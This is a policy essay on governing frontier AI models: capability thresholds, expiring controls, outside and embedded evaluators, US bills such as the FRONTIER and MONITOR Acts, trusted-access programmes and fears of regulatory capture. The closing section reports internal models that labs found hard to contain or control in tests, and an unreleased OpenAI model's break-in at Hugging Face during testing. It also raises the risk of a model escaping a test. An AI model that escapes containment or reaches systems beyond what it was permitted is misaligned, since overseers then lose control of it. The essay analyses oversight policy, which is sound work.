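A threshold also has to specify whether it concerns what a model can do or what it will do when users ask. A company's closed model may have dangerous knowledge but reliably refuse to share it. A rule based only on ability would treat that model like an open-weight model whose users can remove the refusals. But if the rule considers only behaviour, it ignores the risk that someone could steal the weights and do the same. A sensible rule would probably use ability to decide how well the company must guard the weights, and behaviour to decide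 whether it may sell access.

China's draft export rules show how hard it is to write a threshold that officials can apply. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three ways for a model to qualify:

- It took at least 10^26 computing operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations of performance, usage, safety or other measures.

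No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the parameter threshold, but developers choose a model's parameter count and could keep it just below the limit. The draft names no organization to produce the rankings, and existing rankings often disagree. None of the three measures shows directly whether a model can attack a network or design a virus.

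The Fable 5 dispute did not settle who decides in the United States. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a process. Each of them had an interest in the result. The developer wanted to sell its model, and officials were in a legal fight with that developer. Amazon, which reportedly raised the alarm, hosts Anthropic's models but also sells its own. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators would help with the measurements, as long as the companies did not choose the evaluators. A public official would still have to make and defend the decision.

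### How can the line move back?

Any fixed line will become outdated. Amodei says Anthropic learned this from its own safety rules. He writes that a company following a rigid list of requirements is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to change than a company's own rules, which it can revise fairly easily.

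A line can instead move as the technology advances. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that the model was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the limit rises as other developers' models improve, with no upper bound. If closed models became able to disable power grids, Moonshot could publish a model nearly as capable and still meet its aim. A top-ten rule like China's has a different defect, because it always applies to ten models, even if none of them is dangerous.

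Governments can relax controls, as the US government did with reactors, encryption and, after 18 days, Fable 5. But they cannot always tighten them later, because published weights cannot be recalled. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the danger from open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That irreversibility is a good reason to be cautious about a first release, but a weaker reason to restrict closed models for long, since a company can withdraw them.

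Temporary controls often become permanent because the officials who run them have little reason to give them up. An expiry date can help, though not reliably. Congress let the power behind the NSA's phone records programme lapse in 2020, but it renewed another major surveillance law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date for AI controls would be more effective if the government had to publish new evidence before each renewal, for example that the restricted model was still well ahead of any model the public could download. Once open-weight models matched the restricted model, the restriction would mostly burden lawful users.

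Private interests can also keep the state from taking back work it has opened to companies. When the US cyber strategy of March 2026 called for a larger private role, Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, called private counterattacks "an incredibly dumb idea". The national cyber director then said that the administration did not aspire to enlist companies for offensive operations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. Yet in August President Trump set up the programme for vetted firms, and Steptoe thinks it could create a new industry of offensive cyber contractors. The staff, investors and lobbyists of such an industry would have a reason to oppose any future government that wanted to take the work back.

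## How can control be divided between companies and the state?

Most proposals for sharing control leave the weights with the company that trained the model and give a public body some power over its release or use. Two would move training into a joint or public project.

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who chooses users | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing with a power to block | Company | Company, unless an agency stops it | Company | Agency, subject to the courts |
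| Trusted access | Company | Company | Company or officials | Whoever controls the list |
| Classified government testing | Company | Company, after a government review | Company | Agency |
| Licensed private regulators | Company | Company, under the regulator's standards | Company | State, which can withdraw the regulator's licence |
| Allied partnership | Partnership | Member governments | Member governments | Any government with a veto |
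| Central project with divided powers | State | Expert board | Project leaders, within the board's limits | Board on paper, perhaps the president in practice |

### Outside testing with a power to block

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require companies to undergo outside evaluation if they train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report and publish a review. A government agency could then pursue fines, stop further launches or, in extreme cases, restrict a model that customers already use.

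The framework also offers legislators several ways to limit the agency's power. One would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. It could intervene only if the company had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. That rule would probably have prevented officials from taking Fable 5 offline in June, which may be part of its appeal to Anthropic. But it would also prevent them from acting on a danger they knew about, perhaps from secret intelligence, if the evaluator had missed it.

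The evaluator would then have more influence over release than the agency, and the company would normally pick the evaluator. Anthropic admits that companies may look for a lenient one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign the best ones at random.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes letting the government block an AI model after independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

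All of this depends on having enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar plan, points out that testing before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every new model. The government might do this work faster and more independently than a private testing industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine and that industry barely exists yet.

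### What Congress would let officials stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company could release a model without asking permission, as long as it published a report on the risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", where a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

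*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access. Officials could, for example, block only unvetted customers from using a model's hacking skills, if the developer could separate them from other customers. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export-control letter on those grounds, though an official could still send one by citing a different reason.

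The word "imminent" may not suit biological risks. A model that made a pandemic slightly more likely in each of the next ten years might be far more dangerous than one about to cause a billion dollars of damage, but the secretary would find it harder to call the pandemic risk imminent.

Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

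Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of an AI safety package, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This reverses the burden of the FRONTIER Act. A secretary who issues an emergency order has to explain it, whereas an official who withholds approval can wait while the company loses money every day. Requiring approval in advance protects the public better against a hurried launch, but it also makes it easier for a vindictive official to hurt a company, unless the law sets a deadline and requires written reasons.

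The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is only an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer reports that the act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, AI's cyber abilities would double almost four times in those 18 months.

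| Proposal | Who examines the model | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluator | Further launches and, in extreme cases, existing services |
| Amodei's November principles | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Unsafe models, and early use of a model to build its successor |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifier, for the largest companies | Development, release or internal use, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
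| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Dangerous models, and overly fast growth in capabilities |

None of these is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

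### Who picks the trusted users?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave chosen defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports a large amount of free software. Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled and decided who could use the model.

A developer can choose users quickly and knows what its model does. But its choice affects which businesses will be safer than their competitors. Mosk found that organizations with early access disclosed many more flaws. Early access is worth money to Google and Microsoft because they sell cloud and security services. A small hospital that the developer turns away has nobody to appeal to.

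By late June, officials were choosing some users themselves, through the list attached to Commerce's letter on Mythos 5 and the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. The government can recognize foreign intelligence front companies that a private firm may miss. But it can also exclude a company it dislikes. Foreign hospitals and banks also have even less influence over Washington than over a supplier that wants their business.

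The American rules on dangerous pathogens suggest a way to divide control over access to AI models. The FBI checks the people who will handle the pathogens, but it does not decide which research is worth doing. For AI, a government office could check applicants against published grounds for refusal, while the developer or a non-profit body judged who needed the model. Applicants could appeal either decision. Approved users would still have to be monitored, because a vetted firm may employ a criminal or have its passwords stolen. If the state did the monitoring itself, it would learn a good deal about the weaknesses of private networks.

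### Classified tests for weapons abilities

A government could also test only the abilities that bear on weapons and leave the rest to private evaluators. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would set up the government testing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

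Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances for this work. He is right about clearances, because nobody can test whether a model can reveal a weapons secret without knowing the secret. American nuclear officials have already worked with Anthropic on this problem without the government needing to take over the model. In 2025 they helped the company build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, and Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

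The NSA is a questionable choice of tester, because it has a reason to keep flaws secret for use in spying and has little expertise in biological viruses. A civilian body such as CAISI could run the tests with staff who have security clearances and borrow biologists from the national laboratories. The deadline prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could also let a dangerous model through if an understaffed agency doesn't finish testing in time.

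### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model before release shows what it can do, but reveals little about how the company trained it or used it before then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and by November it had begun working with such a team. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for legislation that would require this of all companies.

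Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest firms. The precedent is mixed because Federal Reserve supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023 but, according to the Fed's own review, did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Evaluators without powers of their own need an official who must respond when they raise an alarm. A purely voluntary arrangement is also weak because a company under pressure can end it.

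### Private regulators with a public licence

Dean Ball proposed a different division in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The state would supervise the private bodies without judging each model.

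Specialists could revise such standards much faster than Congress can amend a statute, and a president who wanted to punish one company would have to go through an organization he did not run. But private regulators would compete for the developers' business, and leniency is an easy way to attract it. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and got top grades for many that later failed. Protection from lawsuits would also remove one reason for developers to be careful.

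Legislators have adopted part of the idea. California recently passed a law on independent verification organizations, and the governor's advisers now want to require outside testing and let the state shut down a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

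In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes such verifiers, praises the bill and calls for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the July text would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so their main fear would be losing their licence. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is partly a moral decision, and according to Cordelli's argument, officials should make it.

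### Allied and divided projects

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership in which American companies and allied governments would train frontier models together. The partners would hold the weights jointly, so no company or president could decide alone how to use them. Other countries could import advanced chips only if they had a certified system for regulating AI.

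Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, shows that shared control between states and companies can last. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty in 1970 to develop enrichment together. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy firms own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises security and exports of the technology and must decide unanimously. Urenco has supplied civilian reactors for decades. But having more partners also meant there were more places from which the technology could be stolen. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs.

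An AI partnership would also be less equal than Urenco. Most of the leading AI companies and a large share of the chips are American, so the United States could threaten to continue alone. The allies would have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but stopping exports of those machines would also hurt the allies.

Hastings-Woodhouse's centralized project would instead rely on an expert board inside one government, so it would depend heavily on whether the law protects the board's members from dismissal in practice. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. A president would find it harder to remove a foreign government's veto.

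### Do these rules protect the largest companies?

According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. President Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint about Amodei's September essay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two complaints conflict, since the same rules can hardly both entrench the leading companies and ruin them.

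Sacks's worry has a sound economic basis. A hypothetical $20 million evaluation would use 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Trusted access also favors companies that keep their weights private, because a company that publishes its weights cannot vet who downloads them.

The usual reply to the complaint about costs is that small companies are exempt. The FRONTIER Act's verifier requirement applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This exemption answers most of the complaint but leaves a safety gap, since small biological design tools would fall far below these limits. The proposed 90-day wait before a model may help build its successor would also constrain the leading developers most. Their rivals abroad might not observe it, and the wait is about as long as the gap Raschka measured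 between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public closed ones.

Weak rules may serve the leading companies better than strict ones. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. If he is right, the draft is better evidence of regulatory capture than Anthropic's support for regulation alone.

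Companies can also benefit when a modest federal law overrides stronger state ones. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said an earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in place, which would remove much of that objection.

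Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes both regulating AI companies and reducing their market power. Her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress to approve its charter, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. But this process could favor large companies, which can afford the most lobbyists, and renewals would give politicians a regular opportunity to punish companies they disliked.

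### Models that never go on sale

Rules about release don't cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for internal use. In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

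A model can be dangerous even if a company keeps it private. A thief can steal it, and it can act on the company's own computers, escape from a test, or help build a stronger successor. If a company used such a model for years without selling it, the company would have a capability that neither the public nor the state could match, as Noah Smith fears.

Several proposals would miss this case. A rule that required approval only for release would not apply until the company wanted to sell something. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted the bill, but the bill would apparently not have covered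 it, because the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. Large developers would normally have to send the government a summary of its risks every three months, and the secretary could suspend internal use in an emergency. But a company can train, test and start using a new model in less than three months, and the secretary could act only on a danger somebody had noticed. Embedded evaluators would help most here because they could see an internal model before its developer chose to report it. They would need secure offices and strict limits on what they could copy, or they would give thieves another way to steal from the developer.

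Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development is not enough. He and Senator Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would settle the question of internal models by forbidding companies to build the most powerful ones. If the ban applied only to companies, however, government laboratories would become the only lawful place to build them.
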